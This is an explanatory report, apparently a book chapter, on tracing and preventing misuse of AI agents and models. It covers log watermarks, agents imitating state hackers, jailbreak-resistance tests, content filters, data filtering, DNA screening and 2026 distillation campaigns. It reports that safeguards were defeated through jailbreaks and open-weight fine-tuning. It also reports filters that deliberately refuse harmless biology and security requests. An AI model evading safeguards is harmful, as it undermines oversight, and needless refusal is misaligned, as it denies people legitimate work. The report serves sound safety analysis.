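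The watermark is convincing only over many decisions. If the extra entries match the expected pattern at 30 decisions in a row, the chance of a coincidence is about one in a billion. But in one of the two sets, an agent made only about 1.4 usable decisions per task, so reaching 30 would take about 21 tasks. So the method is better at showing whose agent a reseller has been selling than whose agent took one harmful action.

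*TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is also designed to detect tampering with the record of a coding agent's work. It hides an owner's label in the way the agent reads files, then adds harmless extra steps that act as seals on the steps before them. The seals detected 95.5% to 100% of single edits and usually showed which part of the record had changed. Agents solved 26.9% of their tasks with the marks and 26.3% without them.

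The label has only 64 possible values, which is too few to identify one customer among thousands. The seals also don't protect the full text of commands or their results, so somebody could alter those without being detected. Anyone who can check the marks can also forge them, because both require the same secret key, so a court would have to trust whoever held that key.

Zeng and colleagues recommend ordinary cryptographic logs when a trusted party writes them and later users keep the signatures. In one common design, each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changes an entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. A provider that keeps its own logs can use this design, so behavioural watermarks are useful mainly for logs that other parties handle.

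### AI agents that imitate state hackers

The methods so far rely on a mark or a record. Analysts who investigate state hackers also use habits, such as a group's preferred tools and the order in which it uses them. If many groups hand their attacks to the same AI models, those habits may disappear. An attacker could also tell an agent to copy another group's habits, leading analysts to blame the wrong group.

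*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a common label for state-linked hacking groups. The researchers told agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five groups: three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. Each agent received a description of its group based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques and the groups that use them. The researchers ran each imitation against two AI defenders on each of two practice networks, for a total of 20 experiments.

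All 20 attacks began with the same techniques, whichever group the agent was imitating. Differences appeared only later, and only on the simpler company network, where all ten attacks succeeded. There, 55% to 80% of the techniques an agent used were in the official profile of its assigned group. In eight of those ten attacks, the agents also used the same tactic, which was in none of the profiles. On the more strongly divided military network, the defenders won or drew all ten attacks.

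Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now operate like state hackers, and that attribution based on techniques is collapsing. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because hacking groups share many techniques, and an attack that matches one group's profile by 55% to 80% might match several others about equally well. The study measured techniques, success and detection, but not whether analysts could identify the attackers. A better test would be to give analysts a mix of real and imitated attacks without telling them which were which.

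The agents also left out much of the evidence analysts use to identify attackers. None of them wrote custom malware or concealed its communications as the real groups do, and they hardly used phishing. Investigators linked NotPetya to Russian military intelligence partly through code and infrastructure from earlier attacks, which an agent wouldn't reproduce from a description of a group's techniques. The identical openings may not deprive analysts of much evidence, since they already consider many common techniques too generic to identify anyone.

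Every attacker used the same model, and the main experiments used the same supporting software, so some of the similarity may come from those choices. In a preliminary test with different software, agents again reproduced the distinctive techniques of two groups. The model also drafted the reports on which techniques the agents used, though a person checked them against the logs. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, a company that develops AI for cybersecurity and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

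Still, even partial imitation could weaken the evidence. A distinctive habit points to one group only if few other suspects share it, and AI agents could let many of them copy it. Analysts would then have to rely more on servers, payments, informants and intercepted messages.

AI also creates a new source of evidence, because a group that runs its agents on a commercial model leaves a record with the provider, unlike human hackers working by hand. Investigators may therefore be able to trace a group's accounts, even if its habits become harder to recognise. If the group runs an open-weight model on its own machines, its habits would still be harder to recognise, but there would be no provider record to trace.

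### Logging duties in the EU

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists high-risk uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management, and safety components in some regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, while one that compares prices or writes software usually would not.

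Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor how it is working. The Act lists in detail what to record only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. These must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

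The company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, requires something different. Six months is ample for the search that Chocron and colleagues propose if someone notices the harm quickly, but it may be too short for an intrusion that stays hidden for a year.

These duties don't yet apply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. One reason for the delay was to give companies time to use technical standards, which are still being prepared.

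Even when the duties apply, they will do little to help trace deliberate misuse. Criminals won't keep logs that could be used against them, and the Act doesn't cover people who use an AI system for purely personal purposes. The logs should be more useful for establishing what went wrong when a hospital's or employer's system harms someone, because the organisation responsible is already known and the authorities can act against it.

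### Identifiers for agents

Agents could instead identify themselves as they act. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Chan and others to make agents' activity more visible through identifiers and logs. An identifier might show a website that its visitor is an AI agent, which company issued the identifier and how to report a problem, but it needn't reveal the owner's name. Similarly, any witness can write down a car's number plate, but only the authorities can look up the driver's details.

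Tracing an agent by an identifier would be quicker than planting a mark, because the victim would know immediately which company to contact. But a malicious operator could leave the identifier off or use someone else's. To prevent this, websites would have to verify identifiers and turn away agents without one. Identifiers would then serve partly to keep unidentified agents out, and websites would also need a way to tell agents from people. If they asked visitors to prove that they were human, this would burden even people who had never used an agent.

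A permanent identifier would also let websites track an agent, and therefore its owner, from one site to another. Issuing a different identifier for each website would reduce this risk, as long as the issuer kept the list connecting them private. South Korea's experience with real names suggests that thieves would target such a list.

### The privacy of ordinary users

The protocol by Chocron and colleagues avoids some of these problems because ordinary operators don't have to register or identify themselves in advance. The provider runs the search internally, and the investigator doesn't see unrelated sessions. The provider is supposed to accept requests only from authorised investigators with a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests and keep a record for auditors.

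But a match shows only that an agent read the planted content, not that it did anything wrong. If an investigator marks a public web page, every agent that visits the page in that window may match, including those of innocent users. A government could plant a mark on an opposition party's website to find out whose agents read it. The safeguards would protect those users only if the provider was willing and legally able to refuse the government's request.

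The method also requires providers to store what their customers' agents read, and nearly all of those customers will never be investigated. An agent that manages someone's email may read medical results and messages from people who never agreed to use an AI service. A short storage period would limit the damage from a leak or an overly broad request for data. But victims would then have to report harm quickly, and investigators would have to catch the agent while it was still active.

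False matches are a more immediate problem. Suppose a provider has 100,000 conversations in progress during the window, and one belongs to the agent under investigation. If the others resemble the unmarked conversations in the tests, about 1,500 of them would match at the error rate in the table. With nine planted properties, and at least six required for a match, about 200 would match, and the search would find the right conversation 79% of the time.

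If the agent keeps talking, the investigator could plant a different combination and look for conversations that match both. If the errors were independent, the expected number of innocent matches would fall from 200 to 0.4, but the chance of finding the right conversation would also fall to about 62%. In practice, some innocent conversations would be more likely than others to match twice, such as those of a company whose agent deals with angry callers all day. A provider could reasonably use a single match to decide which conversations to examine more closely, but should require much stronger evidence before suspending anyone or giving their name to the police.

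## Tests of tools meant to prevent harm

Providers can block a request on weaker evidence than they need to punish someone, because a wrongly blocked request leaves an innocent user without an answer, while a false match in a search for a culprit could lead to the loss of their account. But filters check every request, so even a low error rate affects many people, and an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

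### Refusal training and filters

Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers give it dangerous requests, including attempts to trick it, and reward it for declining them. The model keeps its dangerous knowledge, so someone may still get at it with a technique called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker may need only one success. Bengio and colleagues report that in late 2025, attackers who had ten tries at making a model ignore its safeguards succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, a safeguard that stopped 93% of single attempts would still let about half of such attackers succeed.

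Filters are separate AI systems that read a conversation and can stop it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters Anthropic built against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A check that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more capable filter, which reads the answer together with the question, and the system combines the scores from both.

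Anthropic paid outsiders to try to make this system answer eight forbidden questions. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning a technique that got the system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. It took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a technique that got the system to answer all eight.

In 695,000 attempts, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in an older version of the filters. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new filters are probably stronger, but the single weakness found in them is too little data to estimate by how much.

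### Hours needed to defeat a safeguard

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by having its own experts attack them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that these experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. The time required varied greatly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives figures for different kinds of misuse, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* covers a later AISI test.

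| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system tested by AISI | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| System described by Davies | Biology | About 5 hours |
| System described by Davies | Other harmful content | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

How well a model resists attack depends mainly on how much work the company has put into its defences. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Biology is the best-defended area partly because fewer harmless requests resemble dangerous ones, so a strict filter inconveniences fewer people than it would in programming.

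The number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak is an imperfect measure of safety. A novice would probably take much longer to find one, but could use one that someone else had published. The ten-minute result came from a weakness that was already public. Automation may also make human hours less relevant. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

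Providers can repair a weakness once they know about it. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour attack, although AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, one of its most capable models. This is encouraging, but attackers may still find one.

Account records make filters more effective. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. Someone who makes 69 attempts has an even chance of getting through at least once. If the provider closes an account after five blocked attempts, that person needs about 14 accounts to make that many attempts. This is a serious obstacle if opening an account requires a passport, but a minor one if it requires only an email address. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

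### Harmless requests refused

Anthropic tested the new filters on real traffic for a month without letting them block any requests. They would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. The 0.05% includes requests that deserved refusal, but those may be a tiny minority. For example, if one request in 100,000 were dangerous and the filters caught it, they would also refuse 49 harmless ones.

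Safeguards interfere much more with people whose ordinary work resembles an attack. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so users usually received a weaker answer instead of none. Two months later, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update had reduced the number of requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Students and doctors benefited most. Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development, because the filters continued to block requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

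Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small mistake is less likely to let a dangerous one through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more routine programming.

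The filters can remove most of what makes a new model attractive to hackers. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 with the filters on performs about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.8. Honest security experts lose the same improvement. In penetration testing, for example, companies hire people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, but a request for help with this looks the same whether or not the system's owner has agreed to it. Anthropic lists penetration testing among the activities it expects to block until it can better restrict them to "known good actors".

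Some models distinguish far less well than others between hazardous and harmless biological sequences. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to judge whether sequences were hazardous and recorded how often each refused.

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 and far fewer harmless sequences. But if only 1% of the sequences researchers submitted were toxins, about 90% of the sequences Opus 4.8 refused would still be harmless. Haiku 4.5 refused almost no harmless sequences, but it also let every toxin through.

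Better training can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones.

### Removing dangerous training data

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about biology with both peaceful and harmful uses before training a set of language models. The models had much less knowledge of biological threats, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, on about 300 million tokens of text, meant to restore the missing knowledge. Many techniques for removing knowledge from a model after training are much weaker. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed their effects.

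Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attempt, at ten thousand steps, would cost about $50 in computing. They add that it also takes a suitable set of texts and some skill in machine learning.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes on protein sequences, with and without proteins from viruses. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein. In the largest model, removing the viral proteins lowered the average correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for other proteins. Most of the drop came from one family of viruses, and for some other families it was close to zero.

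Removing proteins from the training data had a bigger effect on larger models, which is promising because developers keep building larger ones. Larger models also cost more to repair, but training the largest one on the missing proteins restored its performance for at most about $80 of computing.

Data removal does not suit every kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues note that it seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. A developer also can't remove everything a hacker might use without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

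### Restricting access to vetted users

If a provider knows who its users are, it can give a biologist or security tester abilities that it withholds from the public. Anthropic's Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and the company released it only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic also has a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards on some models. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, then expanded access for defensive work.

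*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends stricter checks for riskier tools. It notes that restricting access reduces misuse and provides a basis for overseeing how people use the tool. Verified users also have a professional reputation to lose, like the hospital doctors who can open a patient's records in an emergency.

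Restricting who can use a model works only as well as the checks on users' identities. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

Restricting a tool also achieves little if outsiders can rebuild it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents could recreate three biological AI tools in 12 hours on a single graphics processor. The agents had each tool's original training data and either the full paper about it or only the abstract, but no internet access.

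All four agents matched a molecular design tool whose code has never been public, at an average cost of about $13 per attempt. Claude Opus 5 also matched ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences to fit a given shape, even when it was given only the abstract. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well on it only by looking up known protein structures instead of designing new ones.

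Copying a restricted tool is harder than these results suggest. Muthupandiyan and colleagues scored each copy on one selected function, and the agents may have remembered ProteinMPNN's public code. The agents also received the right data, which an outsider might have to collect. The result for the unpublished tool is the most worrying, because the agents could not have memorised its code. Developers who restrict access may therefore also need to publish less about their methods and data, which would make it harder for other scientists to check their work.

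### What an open-weight release removes

According to AISI, users who download a model's weights can cheaply undo its refusal training and run it without filters or access checks. Davies says open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers can't repair a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 within hours, but nobody could have recalled it from thousands of private computers if people had downloaded its weights.

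Removing hazardous training data is the main safeguard that still works after a model is released, but few specialised biology models have any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in 95% of the leading language models it examined but in 1.4% of the other biological AI models.

An open-weight release removes the provider's filters and logs, so it weakens both prevention and attribution. The developer therefore can't make up for weaker safeguards by promising to trace misuse. Companies that host open-weight models can restore filters and logs, but only for people who choose to use their services.

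Open-weight models are only months behind leading closed models. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The researcher Sebastian Raschka put the gap in general ability at about three months in December 2026.

Safeguards on a closed model may therefore mainly delay misuse. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and criminals being able to use it. During those months, software companies could use the new model to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers have a comparable model. The filters on Fable 5 are based on the same reasoning. They are meant to stop it from finding software flaws that other widely available models would miss,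 so they cover fewer flaws each time an open-weight model catches up.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can still screen orders from people who use open-weight models. If screening software matches a sequence to a known pathogen or toxin, an expert usually examines it. The company then checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA, because a vaccine laboratory may need a sequence that would be alarming in an order from a private address.

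Tests have found serious gaps. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 companies had filled their disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. None of the fragments was dangerous by itself. The result is still troubling because a buyer can try several companies and only one has to be careless, so a high average standard offers limited protection.

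A later study, published in *Science* in 2025 by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, tested only the screening software and found that it had missed many AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. After their developers updated them, the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they could only estimate which ones would have been harmful. But the study shows that defenders can repair a screening system quickly, as they can repair a filter on a closed model.

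The rules have large gaps as well:

- **United States:** A 2024 White House framework told recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 an executive order called for a revised or new version within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. The framework did not cover purchases made entirely with private money.
- **United Kingdom:** The government published screening guidance in October 2024, but following it is voluntary.
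- **European Union:** In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

Many large companies screen orders voluntarily through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Competitors that skip the checks can charge less and deliver faster. A legal duty to screen would remove that advantage in countries that adopted it, though buyers could still order from elsewhere. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on site. Unless the machine itself screens each sequence, the laboratory avoids the company's check, much as someone who downloads a model avoids the provider's.

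### Tracing engineered DNA to a laboratory

If screening fails, investigators might be able to work out who designed the DNA. Genetic engineers tend to reuse favourite components, join them in particular ways and build on their own earlier designs. Software can learn these habits from sequences of known origin.

In *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (2020), Ethan Alley and colleagues tested whether a model could identify which laboratory a piece of engineered DNA came from. They used plasmids (small rings of DNA) that laboratories had deposited with Addgene, a non-profit organisation that distributes them to other scientists. The model picked the right laboratory from more than 1,300 candidates 70% of the time, and ranked it in the top ten about 85% of the time.

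A public competition then produced better models. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (2022), by Oliver Crook and colleagues, reports improvements of about ten percentage points on both measures. The best models identified the right laboratory about 82% of the time and included it in their top ten about 95% of the time.

A list of ten would save investigators much work, since it rules out more than 99% of the laboratories. But at least nine of the ten are innocent, and the first choice would be wrong about 18% of the time. In the imperfect-attribution model, a defender who needed to be 75% sure before punishing anyone could not act on an average prediction from the 2020 model, but could act on one from the best later models only if the real culprit resembled the laboratories in the competition.

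That assumption is doubtful because those laboratories had shared their work openly under their own names, while a secret weapons programme or a lone attacker may have no known designs for comparison. The software may then rank innocent laboratories because their work looks most similar. Someone who copied a published design could also direct suspicion at whoever published it. An unmodified natural pathogen contains no trace of a designer's habits.

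Alley and colleagues partly addressed overconfidence by adjusting their model's stated probabilities to match how often it was right. If such a model gives a laboratory an 80% chance of being the source, it should be right in about 80% of such cases. Investigators can then combine the prediction with other evidence, such as purchase records and interviews. They would still have to identify a person within the laboratory, as they had to after the 2001 anthrax letters, when genetic evidence led to a flask that many people could have used.

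Screening can stop an order for DNA and, if it fails, help to trace the order later. A DNA company that checks its customers has a name, a delivery address and the exact sequence, which may be better evidence than a list of similar laboratories. Tracing software is most useful when no company has such a record.

For a pandemic, though, tracing is a poor substitute for screening. It might deter a state or a well-known laboratory, but even if it identified the right source, the pathogen would already have spread.

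### When prevention also deters

Some safeguards also deter by denial. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that removing training data usually slows or deters people rather than blocking them completely. The $80 of computing that Maiwald and colleagues needed would not deter anyone with a serious plan, but having to find the right data and learn how to train a model might. GovAI warns that coding agents could do much of this work, which would weaken the deterrent even if the safeguard stayed the same.

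Defeating a safeguard can also leave an attacker with a worse tool. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that got past older filters and found that the protected model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who has to check every answer for mistakes may find the model less useful than a textbook.

AISI's figures can't show when real attackers would stop. Its experts are paid to continue for seven hours, while a curious teenager might give up after ten minutes and a state laboratory might assign a team for a year. Attackers can also switch models, so a seven-hour barrier on one achieves little if a similarly capable model takes ten minutes to break or an open-weight model is good enough for their purpose. But some users do seem to give up. An AI company's abuse report describes a lab that abandoned its efforts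 against a better-protected model.

Honest users also respond to obstacles. A virologist whose questions Fable 5 keeps blocking could apply for verified access if the provider recognises her institution. If she works alone, or in a country where her documents are hard to check, she may find it easier to download an open-weight model and do her legitimate work there, with no filter or log.

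## What AI companies' abuse reports show

Hired testers can show how long a safeguard holds, but only an AI company can see how real attackers respond when it blocks, bans or publicly names them. Some companies publish abuse reports describing such cases. These reports are observational evidence. The company chooses which cases to describe, it doesn't name offenders at random, and outsiders can rarely check the logs. But a few offenders appear in more than one report, so readers can see what they did after a company exposed them.

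### What a provider can see

A provider can see each request and answer, the account and internet address it came from, how the customer paid, and technical details sent with the request (metadata). A single conversation may still reveal very little. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a network of fake dating apps in which Claude played thousands of invented people and handled about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it.

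Illicit distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, is just as hard to recognise from one request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic links accounts to each other through shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. To link them to an organisation, it also needs information from outside its own logs. In the February cases, which involved three Chinese AI companies, Anthropic matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot and used metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of the third campaign fitted MiniMax's published product plans. In some cases, other companies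 had seen the same activity on their own systems. Anthropic could therefore identify the sponsor, and sometimes individuals, even though the accounts were fraudulent.

The account holder may also be a victim. In one Anthropic case, criminals stole a company's API key, which works like a password for software that uses the model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Anthropic suspects they belonged to the extortion group ShinyHunters. SecurityBrief describes a Google case in which an intruder broke into a company's cloud account and switched on its AI services. In both cases, the provider's records would point first to the company whose key or account had been misused.

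Resellers also make it harder to attribute misuse. Anthropic found that Moonshot was secretly forwarding some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. One of those customers, who was probably affiliated with the Chinese army and had never chosen to use Claude, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. Tracing the request only as far as Moonshot would have identified the company responsible for the fraud, but not the person conducting the surveillance.

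### Bans and replacement accounts

A provider's main penalty is to ban the account. It can also block requests, demand proof of identity, warn other companies and inform the authorities, but it can't fine or arrest anyone. A ban therefore sets the offender back by roughly the money and effort it takes to get another account.

Bans often cost large campaigns very little. The three labs that Anthropic named in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges, or about 670 exchanges per account. If each account cost $10 to set up (an invented figure), the accounts would have cost $240,000, or 1.5 cents per exchange, before any charge for using the model. If Anthropic had closed every account after 20 exchanges, the same campaign would have needed 800,000 accounts costing $8 million, so banning accounts quickly matters more than banning them permanently.

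The labs usually buy access from proxy services, which resell American models in countries where the providers don't offer them. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' traffic with that of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi, so the account a request came from was poor evidence of which company had sent it.

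Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together. Attribution makes incapacitation more effective in this case, whether or not it deters anyone. The organisation can respond by using each account less. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of only five or six a day per account. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A daily limit on each account's use would catch Alibaba's accounts much sooner than Moonshot's.

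Anthropic can also require suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and it bans those that fail, which raises the price of a replacement account.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation is the best before-and-after case because Anthropic named the same three companies twice. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. On 8 September three American agencies published a joint warning about six Chinese companies. Two days later Anthropic named seven companies, including all three from February.

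| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
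| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | – | – |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | – | – |

Moonshot's total rose almost sevenfold and DeepSeek's about eightyfold. These increases are much weaker evidence that naming the companies failed than they first appear.

Anthropic strengthened its detection during the year, so it may have found a larger share of the traffic. If it detected 10% of Moonshot's exchanges before February and 68% of them in the summer, the total could have risen without any increase in Moonshot's actual traffic. Better detection could explain DeepSeek's increase only if Anthropic had caught barely 1% of its traffic the first time. That is less plausible, but it is possible because Anthropic counts only the exchanges it can attribute to a particular company.

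The periods also differ. Anthropic gave no dates for the February totals, and the September totals cover periods from two weeks to three months. If Anthropic counted DeepSeek's traffic during an unusually busy fortnight, the daily average would be misleading. The totals may also measure different activities. Most of the exchanges attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were for tidying up material Zhipu had already collected.

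The labs also had more to gain by the summer, because Anthropic had released better models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's earlier campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Naming the labs might have discouraged them slightly, but less than the better models attracted them.

Above all, there is no comparison group. The four companies that Anthropic first named in September would be a natural one, but Anthropic has published no earlier figures for them. If their traffic grew twentyfold over the same months, Moonshot's sevenfold increase might even mean that naming it had slowed the growth.

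The reports show that publicly naming the labs did not make them stop. DeepSeek and Moonshot were still distilling Claude months after Anthropic accused them. In September, OpenAI also accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). MiniMax seems to have changed its methods. Anthropic found that MiniMax had used a shell company with no obvious connection to it to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect users' exchanges for training. If MiniMax set this up after February, it may have responded to exposure by hiding better, but Anthropic does not give the date.

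### The American advisory and China's reply

The government warning of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a much weaker claim than direction, and it would not make China responsible for the companies' conduct under the effective-control test that international courts apply to private groups.

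The advisory lists the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot copied, and the abilities they wanted, without explaining how the agencies know. Some details are also doubtful. It says DeepSeek's copying took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but DeepSeek's list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt.

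The agencies also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic, Fable's developer, reported that only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. It describes attempts by Zhipu to distill Fable, but none by Moonshot. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies had evidence that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish, which is a serious weakness if the accusation is used to justify a penalty.

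China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-owned *Global Times*. The ministry called the allegations groundless and accused the United States of double standards, saying that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. As reported, the ministry defended distillation as a technique but did not address the fake accounts or stolen payment cards.

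The ministry's support may partly explain why the accusations had so little effect. The students who passed off a Chinese model as their own in 2024 apologised because people whose opinion mattered to them disapproved, but a Chinese lab accused by an American rival can expect its government to defend it. There was also no clear sign that customers objected. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, showing that Chinese models were used more than American ones every week for 19 weeks in a row up to early September. Many of those customers may have cared mainly about price.

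### Penalties so far

Few penalties yet exist for distillation itself. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would create a public list of offenders and allow sanctions. The Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill without objection, and that the White House considers existing computer-crime and trade-secret laws inadequate for distillation on this scale. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

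Critics of the bill object that the list might depend on AI companies' disclosures, without independent checks, and that it relies on breaches of terms of service, which each company writes and can change. They would limit the list to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying, and require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. These changes would make it harder for a company to get a competitor punished just by accusing it.

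A second bill, introduced in October, would have the federal government advise companies on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

The US government's most powerful existing penalty is probably the Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before they supply the companies on it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. This matches the situation in the blame game where a victim knows who is responsible but expects that punishing them would bring too much harm on itself. China's threat of countermeasures increases that expected harm.

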